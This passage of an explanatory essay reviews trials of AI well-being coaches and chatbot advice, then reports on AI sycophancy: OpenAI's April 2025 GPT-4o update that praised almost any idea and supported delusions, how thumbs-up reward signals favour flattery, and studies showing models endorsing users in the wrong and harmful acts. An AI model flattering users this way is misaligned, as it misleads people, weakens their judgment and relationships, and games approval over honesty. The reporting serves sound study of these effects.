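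Institutions could run these programs and improve conditions too. According to AUSA's *Building Resilience* (2010), Army leaders told the Senate that year that they were also addressing the causes of stress from repeated deployments. Bristol had expanded its counseling and other support over the same years, according to Medical Xpress (2021). But training is usually cheaper than sending soldiers to war less often or giving employees less work, so an institution may offer only the training. Fleming concludes that employers have to "change the workplace and not just the worker", but his survey is stronger evidence that the programs disappoint than that changing the workplace would do more.

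A program that succeeds in raising scores may also hide a real problem, much as Ehrenreich worried that gratitude makes people accept low pay. Women in the Army scored lower than men on trust. The psychologists who had helped design the questionnaire suggested research on how to help female soldiers "attain the same morale as male soldiers". Eidelson and colleagues replied that the psychologists had failed to mention the high rate of sexual assault against women in the Army, which superiors sometimes covered up. If that was why the women trusted the Army less, their low scores were accurate. Training that raised those scores without reducing the assaults might have made the women feel better, but would have hidden a reason for the Army to act.

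## AI coaches that assign the exercises

A chatbot can pick an exercise for one person on a given evening, while an institution that teaches thousands of people has to give most of them the same exercises at the same time. In the most relevant trial of such an app, students who had it for six weeks were in a somewhat better mood than students who got nothing. But people gain about as much from ordinary happiness exercises, and there is little evidence that adding AI makes the exercises work better.

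### From a mood check to an exercise

Flourish is a phone app that a California company, Flourish Science, launched in 2024. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, describe how it works. A session starts with a short check-in about the user's mood. If a student enters that she is tense about an exam on Thursday, the app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks about it. Over several messages, it helps her name the feeling and tells her a little relevant psychology. Then it suggests something to do, such as writing down three good things, walking among trees or complimenting a friend. If she reports good news instead, it encourages her to savor it, perhaps by telling someone.

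When she finishes, she gets a badge, which an AI model labels according to Seligman's theory of well-being. A streak counter goes up as she keeps using the app, and at the end of the week she receives an AI-written report on how her mood has changed. She can also turn on daily reminders. These features give her reasons to come back for another check-in.

The company wants the app to encourage people to act and connect with others rather than have longer conversations with an AI. Complimenting a friend is a good example, since the friend benefits too.

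Other parts of the loop fit less well with earlier research. At the check-in, people judge their own mood, and in the Stravinsky experiment, people who kept doing that ended up less happy. This may not matter, because answering one question before a conversation is much less intrusive than moving a slider throughout a piece of music. The badges and streaks reward people for using the app, whereas Seligman's group thought people kept up the best exercises because they enjoyed them. A student with a 30-day streak might write down three good things mainly to extend it.

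The company also uses people's ratings of their conversations to adjust the chatbot's style for each user. That should make it more pleasant to talk to, but people may give high ratings to a chatbot that flatters them.

### Six weeks at three colleges

In the fall of 2024, Cachia and colleagues enrolled 486 undergraduates at Chapman University, the University of Washington and Foothill College, a two-year college in California. About four in five were women. Half, chosen at random, got the app and were asked to use it at least two days a week. The other half were on a waitlist and had only their college's usual support. Everyone earned course or research credit for filling in questionnaires at the start and after two, four and six weeks. The team preregistered its hypotheses and published its data.

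| Outcome | Students with the app | Students without it | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affect | No clear change | No clear change | .02 |
| Loneliness | Fell | Fell more slowly | .04 |
| Belonging on campus | Rose | Stayed about level | .03 |
| Closeness to the university | Rose | Stayed about level | .07 |
| Resilience | Rose | Stayed about level | .04 |
| Mindfulness | Stayed level | Fell | .04 |
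| Flourishing (meaning, engagement, relationships) | Stayed level | Fell slightly | .03 |
| Negative affect | No difference between the groups | | .93 |
| Depression, anxiety and stress | No difference between the groups | | .46 or higher |

(A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the app did nothing. Below .05 counts as significant.)

The gap in positive affect was 0.23 standard deviations at week four and 0.33 at week six. If scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of the students with the app were in a better mood at week six than the average student without it. But the students with the app were not clearly in a better mood than at the start of the trial. The gap opened as midterms and deadlines arrived, so the app may have prevented a decline, as the Bristol course seems to have done during the pandemic. The students with the app became calmer, but no more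 energetic.

Most of these results are fragile when taken individually. Cachia and colleagues tested about a dozen outcomes, and if the app did nothing, we would expect fewer than one to pass the .05 threshold by chance. Six passed, which is encouraging. But a student who feels she belongs is usually also less lonely and more cheerful, so one lucky sample of students could produce several of these gains at once. The evidence for a difference in positive affect at week six is much stronger (p = .002).

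Cachia and Zhao work for Flourish Science and sit on its board, and a third author, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, advises the company and owns shares in it. The three authors who recruited the students and collected the data had no such ties. The data are published, so anyone can reanalyze them. These commercial interests don't make the results false, but they are a reason to want a second trial by researchers with no financial stake in the company.

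The waitlist is a bigger problem, as Cachia and colleagues acknowledge. They told the students with the app that it was "science-based". At each follow-up, those students looked up how many activities they had completed and entered the number in the same survey where they reported how they felt. The students on the waitlist had none of this, so the trial can't separate the effect of the exercises from the effects of attention, expectation or a wish to be polite about a free app.

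The students' comments don't settle it either. Asked what using the app was like, 58% mentioned some improvement in their well-being without prompting. 22% of them credited the chatbot, 8% the exercises and 1% the weekly report. People can misjudge what helped them, but if these students were right, talking to something that seemed interested may have mattered more than exercises such as listing three good things.

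The app may have helped regular users more than the overall result suggests, because the analysis included everyone who was offered it and many barely used it. Only 43% met the request to use it two days a week throughout the trial. The students reported using it about 3.5 days a week on average, although their two-week totals work out to about 2.6. Cachia and colleagues put typical use at about 5 to 20 minutes a week. An effect of 0.33 from so little use would be impressive.

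Still, the app's effect is no larger than that of exercises without AI. In the review by Wilkie and colleagues, single happiness exercises beat no treatment by 0.41. This comparison gives no sign that the app is better than a sheet of instructions, though it doesn't show that the app is worse, because the outcomes and participants differ.

### Does the company of a chatbot make people less lonely?

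The students with Flourish became less lonely slightly faster than the others. Cachia and colleagues suspect this was partly because the app encouraged students to do things with other people.

That would fit the results of a trial led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia, with Dunn and Folk, the psychologists behind the strict review of the evidence on happiness. *No Better Than a Notebook* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that nearly 300 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting daily with a very supportive AI companion, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became measurably less lonely, and the AI companion did no better than the journal.

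AI may even replace time with other people without anyone intending it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, and the difference was still present two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most had used it for work rather than companionship. Without it, they asked other people for help and spent more time with people in person.

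A chatbot that tells its user to compliment a friend might therefore reduce loneliness even if chatbots in general do not. But the benefit would then come from the friend, and a written card with the same instruction might work as well.

### Twenty minutes of advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a much larger trial with a better comparison group, but it tested ordinary advice rather than happiness exercises. In the first version of *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o. The August 2026 version covers 6,474 people and three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

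Participants chose health, work or relationships as a topic and filled in questionnaires about their mood and well-being. Most then spent 20 minutes asking a chatbot for advice on that topic. A randomly chosen comparison group spent the same time chatting with it about hobbies and interests. Everyone answered the well-being questions again right afterward and two to three weeks later, when they also reported whether they had followed any advice.

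Most people who asked the chatbot for advice said they had followed it. The share ranged from 74.6% to 79.3%, depending on the chatbot's instructions, according to 山下 (2026), in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*, a Japanese article on the new version. Among people who had only talked about hobbies, 55.4% also said they had followed its advice, since chatbots give tips on hobbies too. Two to three weeks later, the people who had asked for advice were no better off than those who had talked about hobbies.

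The two versions give compatible accounts of how people felt right after the conversation, although they seem to disagree. In the summary of the first, Luettgau and colleagues wrote that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being". ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), another Japanese account of the new version, reports that well-being rose in both groups and then returned to where it had started. The "reduction" in the first version was relative to the group that talked about hobbies. If talking about hobbies raises well-being by three points and talking about problems raises it by two, the second group has gained two points but is one point below the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues also wrote in the first version that the conversations gave people a temporary boost.

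Hobbies could be expected to do better at first. Someone who spends 20 minutes discussing an argument she had with her sister has to think about it, much as people who list hassles have to think about them, while describing her garden is close to savoring. This makes talking about hobbies a hard comparison to beat, like recalling happy memories, which did as well as listing three good things.

The demanding comparison doesn't explain the later result, though, because both groups were back at their starting level by then. Neither kind of conversation seems to have had a lasting effect, but we can't be sure without a third group that had no conversation.

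People who said they followed the advice did report greater gains in well-being than people who had not. This was equally true of people who followed tips about their hobbies. Carrying out almost any plan may improve well-being. Or people who were already ready to change something may have been more likely both to act and to feel better, which is the same problem as with the Bristol students who kept practicing.

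None of this contradicts the Flourish trial. One conversation may be too little, and Cachia and colleagues measured students only while the students still had the app, so they didn't check whether the better mood lasted after the six weeks. But the advice trial shows that a chatbot can change what people do without making them happier. The result was the same for all three models, so it probably wasn't just a weakness of GPT-4o.

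### Two apps for people in distress

Other companies have built well-being chatbots for people who are struggling. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) provides the best evidence on them. It reports a trial in Mexico that gave a random subset of 1,964 women free access to an app called Mindsurf. The app combines a mood diary and audio exercises with a chatbot based on cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits. All of the women had at least mild psychological distress, so the trial doesn't show how the app affects people who are well.

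Access to the app improved mental health by about 0.3 standard deviations over six months. The share of women with at least moderate depression fell by 12.6 percentage points compared with the control group, according to Zijtregtop's *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being*, a summary published by the research institute RFBerlin. The women with the app also slept more, went out more often, and were somewhat more likely to see a therapist.

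The share of women using the app fell from 82% in the first week to 22% after three months, yet the benefits persisted. Extending access beyond the third month increased use but brought no further improvement. The women may have learned skills in the first weeks that they could apply without a phone, such as questioning gloomy thoughts. If so, a well-being app could succeed by teaching people to manage without it, which is hard to combine with a business that depends on subscriptions or daily visits.

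The evidence on Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot, is much weaker. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) followed 1,284 new users who answered questions at the start and again four weeks later. Their average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10 (d = 0.20). They were also more satisfied with their relationships, slept better and left home slightly more often. Two of the four authors work for the company and the other two have received money from it.

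The study had no control group, and people often download such an app at a low moment. Natural recovery can be roughly estimated because life satisfaction at the start correlated at about .53 with life satisfaction four weeks later. If the users were ordinary people having a bad week, their average should rise without any help from about 5.0 to about 5.8 (6.7 − 0.53 × 1.74), closer to the international average of 6.7. That rise is larger than the one Van Swearingen and colleagues saw. Many users had probably been dissatisfied for longer than a week and would recover less on their own, but natural recovery could easily account for a gain of half a point.

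The people who answered both questionnaires were also unusually keen users of Ash, with a median of 39 hours of sessions in four weeks, though the app may have been open and idle for some of that time. The students with Flourish would have spent 20 to 80 minutes over the same period. People who tried Ash, disliked it and left are missing from the averages.

Critics worry that a chatbot that keeps agreeing with people could give them an inflated idea of themselves. The study is more useful on this question, because other trials rarely measure it. Van Swearingen and colleagues asked users how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 4, that "I have special abilities that others do not". The average was 2.19 at the start and 2.18 after four weeks. This is mildly reassuring, but an average can stay the same while a few people, the ones to worry about, change a lot.

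### What AI adds to a printed exercise

Printed instructions for the "three good things" exercise cost almost nothing, need no device and don't record anyone's moods. An AI coach can do several things that printed instructions can't, so the question is which of those things make people happier.

Timing is the most obvious advantage of an AI coach. People can forget a printed exercise sheet, whereas Flourish can suggest a breathing exercise when a user reports feeling tense. Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that Ash may help by being available late at night, when worries keep people awake. This is plausible, but neither team compared well-timed suggestions with the same suggestions at random times. A trial could easily do so by having the app randomize when it sends some participants their suggestions.

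The evidence on **tailoring** is better because the UK researchers tested it directly. In the first version of their trial, only some chatbots had access to a participant's age, questionnaire answers and other details. People followed personalized advice slightly more often, and two to three weeks later they reported slightly higher well-being than people given general advice. But they were still no better off than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think personalization mostly offset the downside of dwelling on a problem.

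Tailoring can also improve a plan without improving the result. *Bloom* (2025) describes an AI coach for physical activity. People who used the coach made more varied and personal plans than a comparison group, and their attitudes to exercise improved more. But their activity did not clearly increase more. Their average daily steps rose by about 700 less than the comparison group's, though the difference could be due to chance.

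People also tailor the suggestions themselves. Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, read the messages that 38 university students sent to an AI well-being coach over a week. Students questioned or changed a suggestion in 5.8% of their messages and accepted one unchanged in 4.9%. One student objected that a 9 p.m. deadline put too much pressure on them. People can't negotiate changes with a printed sheet, and they may be more willing to do an exercise they helped choose. But the study didn't measure whether the students became happier.

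An app with many users could test fit, the idea that different exercises suit different people, by assigning exercises to users at random. Flourish chooses exercises partly based on a user's moods and past use. Unless its designers check whether the exercises help, a system like this might learn which ones people like to finish rather than which ones benefit them.

Badges, streaks and reminders are meant to encourage **persistence**. Among Ash users, those active on more days improved more, and Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest encouraging people to return regularly. But the number of active days explained only about 1% of the remaining differences in life satisfaction, and people who are doing well may find it easier to keep up a habit. In the Mexican trial, which is better evidence, getting women to use the app for longer did not help. In the German replication of the 2005 trial, a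 second assigned week of three good things didn't reliably help either. A reminder may be worthwhile if it gets someone to start, but there's little reason to think a 200-day streak is better than a 20-day one.

That leaves **influence**, where the AI clearly affects what people say they do. An exercise works only if people do it, so a persuasive coach should raise the average benefit. Suppose an exercise raises well-being by 0.2 standard deviations in anyone who does it, and a coach increases the share of people who do it from 55% to 77%, roughly the difference between the two groups in the advice trial. The average gain rises from 0.11 to 0.154. Because the exercise itself has a weak effect, persuading more people to do it adds only 0.044, and a trial would need about 16,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

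AI advice may also influence people less than they report. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between conditions. Some of the people in the British trial who reported following advice might have done the same thing without it.

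If the influence is real, it applies to bad advice too. In the new version of the British trial, more than 65% of people said they had followed the advice even when it was high-risk, meaning a mistake could have had serious consequences. The researchers' filter checked every reply before participants saw it and blocked 0.33% as potentially harmful. Without the filter, 73 of the 6,474 people would have seen at least one of those replies.

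## Chatbots shaped by user approval

A chatbot can do harm just by telling people that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that praised almost any idea. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

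AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy: agreeing with or flattering the user instead of telling the truth or giving good advice. OpenAI had changed how it trained the model, partly to take more account of what users liked, but had not intended to make it sycophantic.

### From a thumbs-up to flattery

A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training in more detail. OpenAI takes a model that can already predict text and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a question, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

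The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to like answers that agree with them.

Suppose a man asks about a quarrel with his sister that was mostly his fault. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. (These numbers are invented.) If user ratings have a weight of w and the older signals have the remaining 1 − w, the honest answer is ahead by

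0.2(1 − w) − 0.3w = 0.2 − 0.5w

With a weight of 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.05 higher than the flattering one. At 0.5, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher, and training starts to favor it. The weight at which the preferred answer changes differs from question to question, so as the weight rises, the model flatters people in more kinds of conversation, even if it has no wish to please anyone.

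OpenAI gives a similar explanation. It believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

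### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, and the company's rules for its models discourage sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but most of their concerns were about its tone and style. The company released the update because of the users' response, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

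The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers people preferred, and by how much they used the model. The training had just made the model better at earning thumbs-up ratings, so earning more of them in the trial would show only that the training had worked. To find out whether the answers were good, somebody had to check them against something other than approval, as the expert testers were informally doing.

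OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when users like the model. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help with advice that people come to regret, but it still relies on them finding out that the advice was bad.

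### What flattery does to a quarrel

The withdrawn update was an extreme case, but milder flattery was common in other companies' models too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on three sets of questions. The questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models endorsed what the writer had done in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

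Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a user who asked a model about having spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. People on Reddit are blunter. For example, Fortune (2026) quotes a popular reply telling someone who had asked about litter in a park that the park had no bins because visitors should take their trash home.

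In the headline result, the models endorsed users "49% more often" than people did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points. The gap was 48 on 3,027 general requests for advice and 51 on the Reddit posts, and their average, weighted by number of questions, is 49. The Reddit figure can't be a relative increase, because people's endorsement rate there was zero. If the gap is in percentage points, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of the general requests, compared with 39% for people.

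Two features of the method make the gap look larger than it would in an ordinary conversation. First, the Reddit rate for people is zero because Cheng and colleagues picked posts that readers had condemned, and a second group of readers would surely have excused a few of the writers. The team also tried other baselines, including judgments from paid online workers, and reached similar conclusions. Second, the rates count only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which for the general requests meant about 885 answers from a typical model, or 29% of the total. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may flatter less.

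Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise make amends.

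| Experiment | People | Effect of flattery on belief in being right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or neutral replies | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined quarrel, with replies labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. Flattery worked about equally well in a warm or neutral tone. It also worked whether people thought a person or an AI had written the reply, so labeling replies as AI-written probably wouldn't protect anyone. When people wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

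People still preferred the flattering replies. They rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. They also rated the two kinds of chatbot as equally objective. This preference makes thumbs-up ratings a risky training signal.

The experiments have the same weakness as the gratitude trials that compared blessings with hassles. The less flattering chatbot disapproved of what people had done instead of staying neutral, so the half-point gap in the live chats could come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them sorry, or both. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral reply, but people often took it as approval. Some people in the third experiment may also have been right about their own quarrels and had no reason to apologize. That objection doesn't apply to the imagined quarrels,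 where Reddit readers had found the person at fault.

The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may help explain how flattery works. The man who quarreled with his sister might feel better after such a reply partly because it never made him think about how she felt.

### Five days with the same adviser

These people each had a single exchange with the chatbot, but many users ask the same one for advice week after week. OpenAI suspected that memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases. Memory might also make a chatbot feel more like a friend, and people are more willing to take advice from a friend.

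Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested the second possibility at Google DeepMind, without varying how much the chatbot flattered people. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting advice from a chatbot about their relationships. They were randomly assigned to three groups. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third's had no information about them.

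Over the week, people felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and more useful. These ratings rose about equally in all three groups, even though the third group's chatbot couldn't learn anything from one day to the next, so the increase came from repeated contact rather than personalization. People may have become better at asking the chatbot questions, or they may just have got used to it. In either case, rising approval over a week doesn't show that a chatbot is giving better advice.

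Memory itself had some effects. Among people whose chatbot remembered them, the rate of revealing personal details grew faster, though they didn't report being more open. They may also have been more willing to accept its plausible suggestions in a later task, but personalization did not make people accept more impossible ones.

More worryingly, after the five days participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with asking people had fallen in the groups whose chatbots had memory or no personalization, but held steady in the group whose chatbot worked from a questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that such a chatbot seems more like a machine and so is harder to treat as a substitute for a friend, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

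Every group used a chatbot, so we can't be sure the AI caused the fall. Five days of thinking about boundaries and strained relationships might make anyone warier of confiding in friends. On the other hand, the team had changed the chatbot's instructions after a pilot in which it sometimes heightened people's emotions. If a company left that behavior in place, the effects might be stronger.

### How people rate advice before and after they act on it

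*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how often chatbots mislead people outside experiments. The team analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, looking for ones that could undermine a person's own judgment in one of three ways. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and the team checked its ratings against human ratings. Some of the team work at Anthropic, which published a summary of the study.

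| What could go wrong | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| The person's beliefs become less accurate | Claude confirms that a user has a rare disease, based on common symptoms | 1 in 1,300 |
| The person adopts value judgments that aren't their own | Claude calls a partner's behavior "toxic" or decides what the user should prioritize | 1 in 2,100 |
| The person acts against their own values | Claude writes a complete message to a romantic interest, and the user sends it unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

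Severe cases were therefore rare, but mild ones occurred in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations, depending on the type. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which well-being coaches also advise on. These figures estimate risk rather than harm, because the team usually couldn't see what people did afterwards. A model that agrees with users too readily may also fail to detect the same fault in another version of itself.

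Anthropic reports that flattery was the most common way conversations risked distorting users' beliefs. Users proposed speculative theories, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "EXACTLY". People also asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer without much argument, so even a perfectly candid chatbot could do their thinking for them.

Claude has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons too, so the team could see how users rated these exchanges. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that people had acted on a judgment or script from Claude. Some users regretted the messages they had sent, and one wrote, "I should have listened to my intuition". But people who had taken on a false belief and apparently acted on it still rated their conversations favorably.

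This suggests a limit to OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction, because later ratings will reveal many bad actions but miss many false beliefs. Someone who sends a cruel message to an ex-partner learns from the reply that it was a mistake, and a later rating can reflect that. But someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory gets no such feedback, and may be just as satisfied a year later.

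The evidence on ratings is limited because few people rate their conversations, and those who do have often had an unusually good or bad experience. The same caution applies to a trend the team found in rated conversations, where moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic says its models became less sycophantic from one generation to the next. People may have begun to bring more personal problems to Claude, or complaints about ordinary mistakes may have dropped out of the sample as the models made fewer of them.

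### Deliberate use and well-being

Anthropic took a different approach in *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026), asking users how their lives were going. It surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. It measured life satisfaction, capability (how able people felt), self-knowledge and relationships, and compared the answers with records of their use of Claude. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that just under 70% said their lives were going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public.

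How much people used Claude's main app, counted in minutes, days and conversations, had almost no relationship with any of the four measures. Using AI on purpose rather than out of habit had a stronger relationship with all four, correlating at 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) reports that 86% of people called their use a deliberate choice and 69% could easily go a day without AI, though 38% sometimes turned to it out of habit.

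These links are modest, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the differences in life satisfaction. Anthropic also says it can't tell from these correlations whether AI use affects well-being, well-being affects AI use, or something else affects both. A person who feels in control of her life will probably report that she controls her use of AI, however AI affects her. That would also explain why the strongest link was with self-knowledge, which covers how well people understand their own decisions.

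The near-zero result for amount of use is just as hard to interpret. If using AI made people slightly lonelier, but people with busy and sociable jobs used it more, the two could cancel out. A randomized trial avoids this problem, and in the one by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely. Surveys also disagree. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people in all 50 states, and Faisal reports that daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression. This is also a correlation, and depressed people may turn to chatbots for company.

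Between March and September, self-rated capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, while the other three measures hardly changed. The youngest users, aged 18 to 24, reported a drop of 0.27. Faisal describes this as a fall in capability overall, but 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) says the drop was on a single question about building new skills and knowledge. A quarter of the youngest users said AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over.

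People whose use of Claude had increased reported slightly higher capability than before, which counts against the conclusion that Claude was making young people less able. Many young people also start a course or a job in September, which can make anyone feel less competent. Anthropic had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI, so it couldn't check whether everyone of that age felt the same.

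Anthropic studied its own product and has a commercial interest in finding that heavy use is harmless. It wrote its own questions instead of using established ones, and only 28% of the March group answered in September. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, told Al Jazeera that validated measures would have been fairly easy to use. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, also noted the conflict of interest but thought the main finding matched his own observations. Researchers with no stake in Claude could provide stronger evidence by randomly assigning users to a feature that helps them plan their use of AI.

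### Feeling better about a mistake

None of these studies shows that flattery makes people happier. Cheng and colleagues measured trust and perceived quality, and the thumbs-up button records only that someone liked an answer. But people who are told they were right probably feel at least a little better for a while.

The happiness exercises mostly rely on true things to make people feel better. The woman with the notebook did get a call from her brother, and if the exercise fails, she has lost ten minutes. (Thanking a powerful person who has wronged you is an exception, since it made people less willing to protest.) The man who quarreled with his sister gets his relief from a false account of the quarrel, and that relief takes away his reason to call her. If he filled in a mood questionnaire right after the conversation, he would probably score higher than if the chatbot had told him to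 apologize, but the score would leave out how his sister felt.

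## Coaching or mild wireheading: the arguments tested on the cases

A flattering chatbot is easy to object to because it makes people feel better by misleading them. Some people are also suspicious of gratitude lists, even though these contain only true things. A writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, feared that much of what people do is a kind of wireheading, because they feel a little better now but lose something more valuable later, and had long been wary of gratitude journaling for this reason. Someone who dislikes her job might write down that her colleagues are nice and her commute is short, feel less discontented, and never look for a better job.

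The writer then argued the other way. A sunset has only potential value until somebody stops to take it in, as do many good things people have got used to. The writer compared working toward later enjoyment to sowing, and enjoyment to reaping. Someone who wants the most value over a whole lifetime shouldn't put off all the reaping until the last day, so a gratitude list can be part of living well. It may also remind people what is worth looking after. The writer acknowledged that if the future matters enough, sowing might always come first, but answered that human psychology doesn't work like that, a reply the writer called "handwavy".

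Someone replied that journaling may be like taking painkillers, which do almost nothing except make a person feel less bad, but may let them get up and go to work. The original writer thought people could call this wireheading that isn't short-sighted, or not call it wireheading at all, as long as they used the word consistently.

The choice matters more when the pleasure lasts. If wireheading is bad only because it is short-sighted, nothing is wrong with an electrode that keeps someone blissful for sixty years while other people look after her body. Anyone who finds that horrifying seems to think something besides feeling good matters.

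### The experience machine

The best-known argument for this is in *The Experience Machine* (1974), where the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they want. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your head and feel as if you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose your experiences for two years at a time and forget that you were in the tank. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. If only feelings mattered, you should plug in for life.

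Nozick thinks we would refuse and gives three reasons. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

In a later version of the argument, from 1989, Nozick drops the machine and asks what parents would wish for their children. Suppose a daughter grows up to be a contented artist, but the critics only pretend to admire her work, her husband is having affairs and her children detest her. She never finds out, so her life feels wonderful to her, but few parents would wish it for her. Nozick concludes that we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to".

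Such reactions may be unreliable, though. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, borrows a point from the philosopher Fred Feldman. In real life, people are bad at pretending and secrets come out, so readers struggle to imagine a victim who never learns the truth. They may be reacting to the misery of discovering it, which the story rules out. A sceptic quoted in *experience machine*, a page of quotations, doubts that everyone would refuse to plug in, since plenty of people want happiness and don't care whether they deserve it. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares Nozick's passage to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in it.

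Nozick's best reply is the case of the parents. Suppose they could choose between two lives for their daughter that would feel exactly the same to her, one with real friends and one with actors. They would almost certainly choose the real friends. They know the two lives feel the same, so they can't be trying to spare her the pain of finding out. A hedonist, who thinks feeling good is the only thing good in itself, can still say they prefer real friends out of habit, because lies usually come out in ordinary life. That's possible, but their preference is hard to dismiss this way.

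Even if Nozick is right, this is not much of an argument against gratitude lists. He thinks the machine's pleasures might be "quite acceptable in limited doses". And the woman with the notebook is responding to a phone call that really happened.

### When happiness counts

As Petersen explains, the philosopher Wayne Sumner holds that happiness makes a person's life go better only if it is informed and autonomous.

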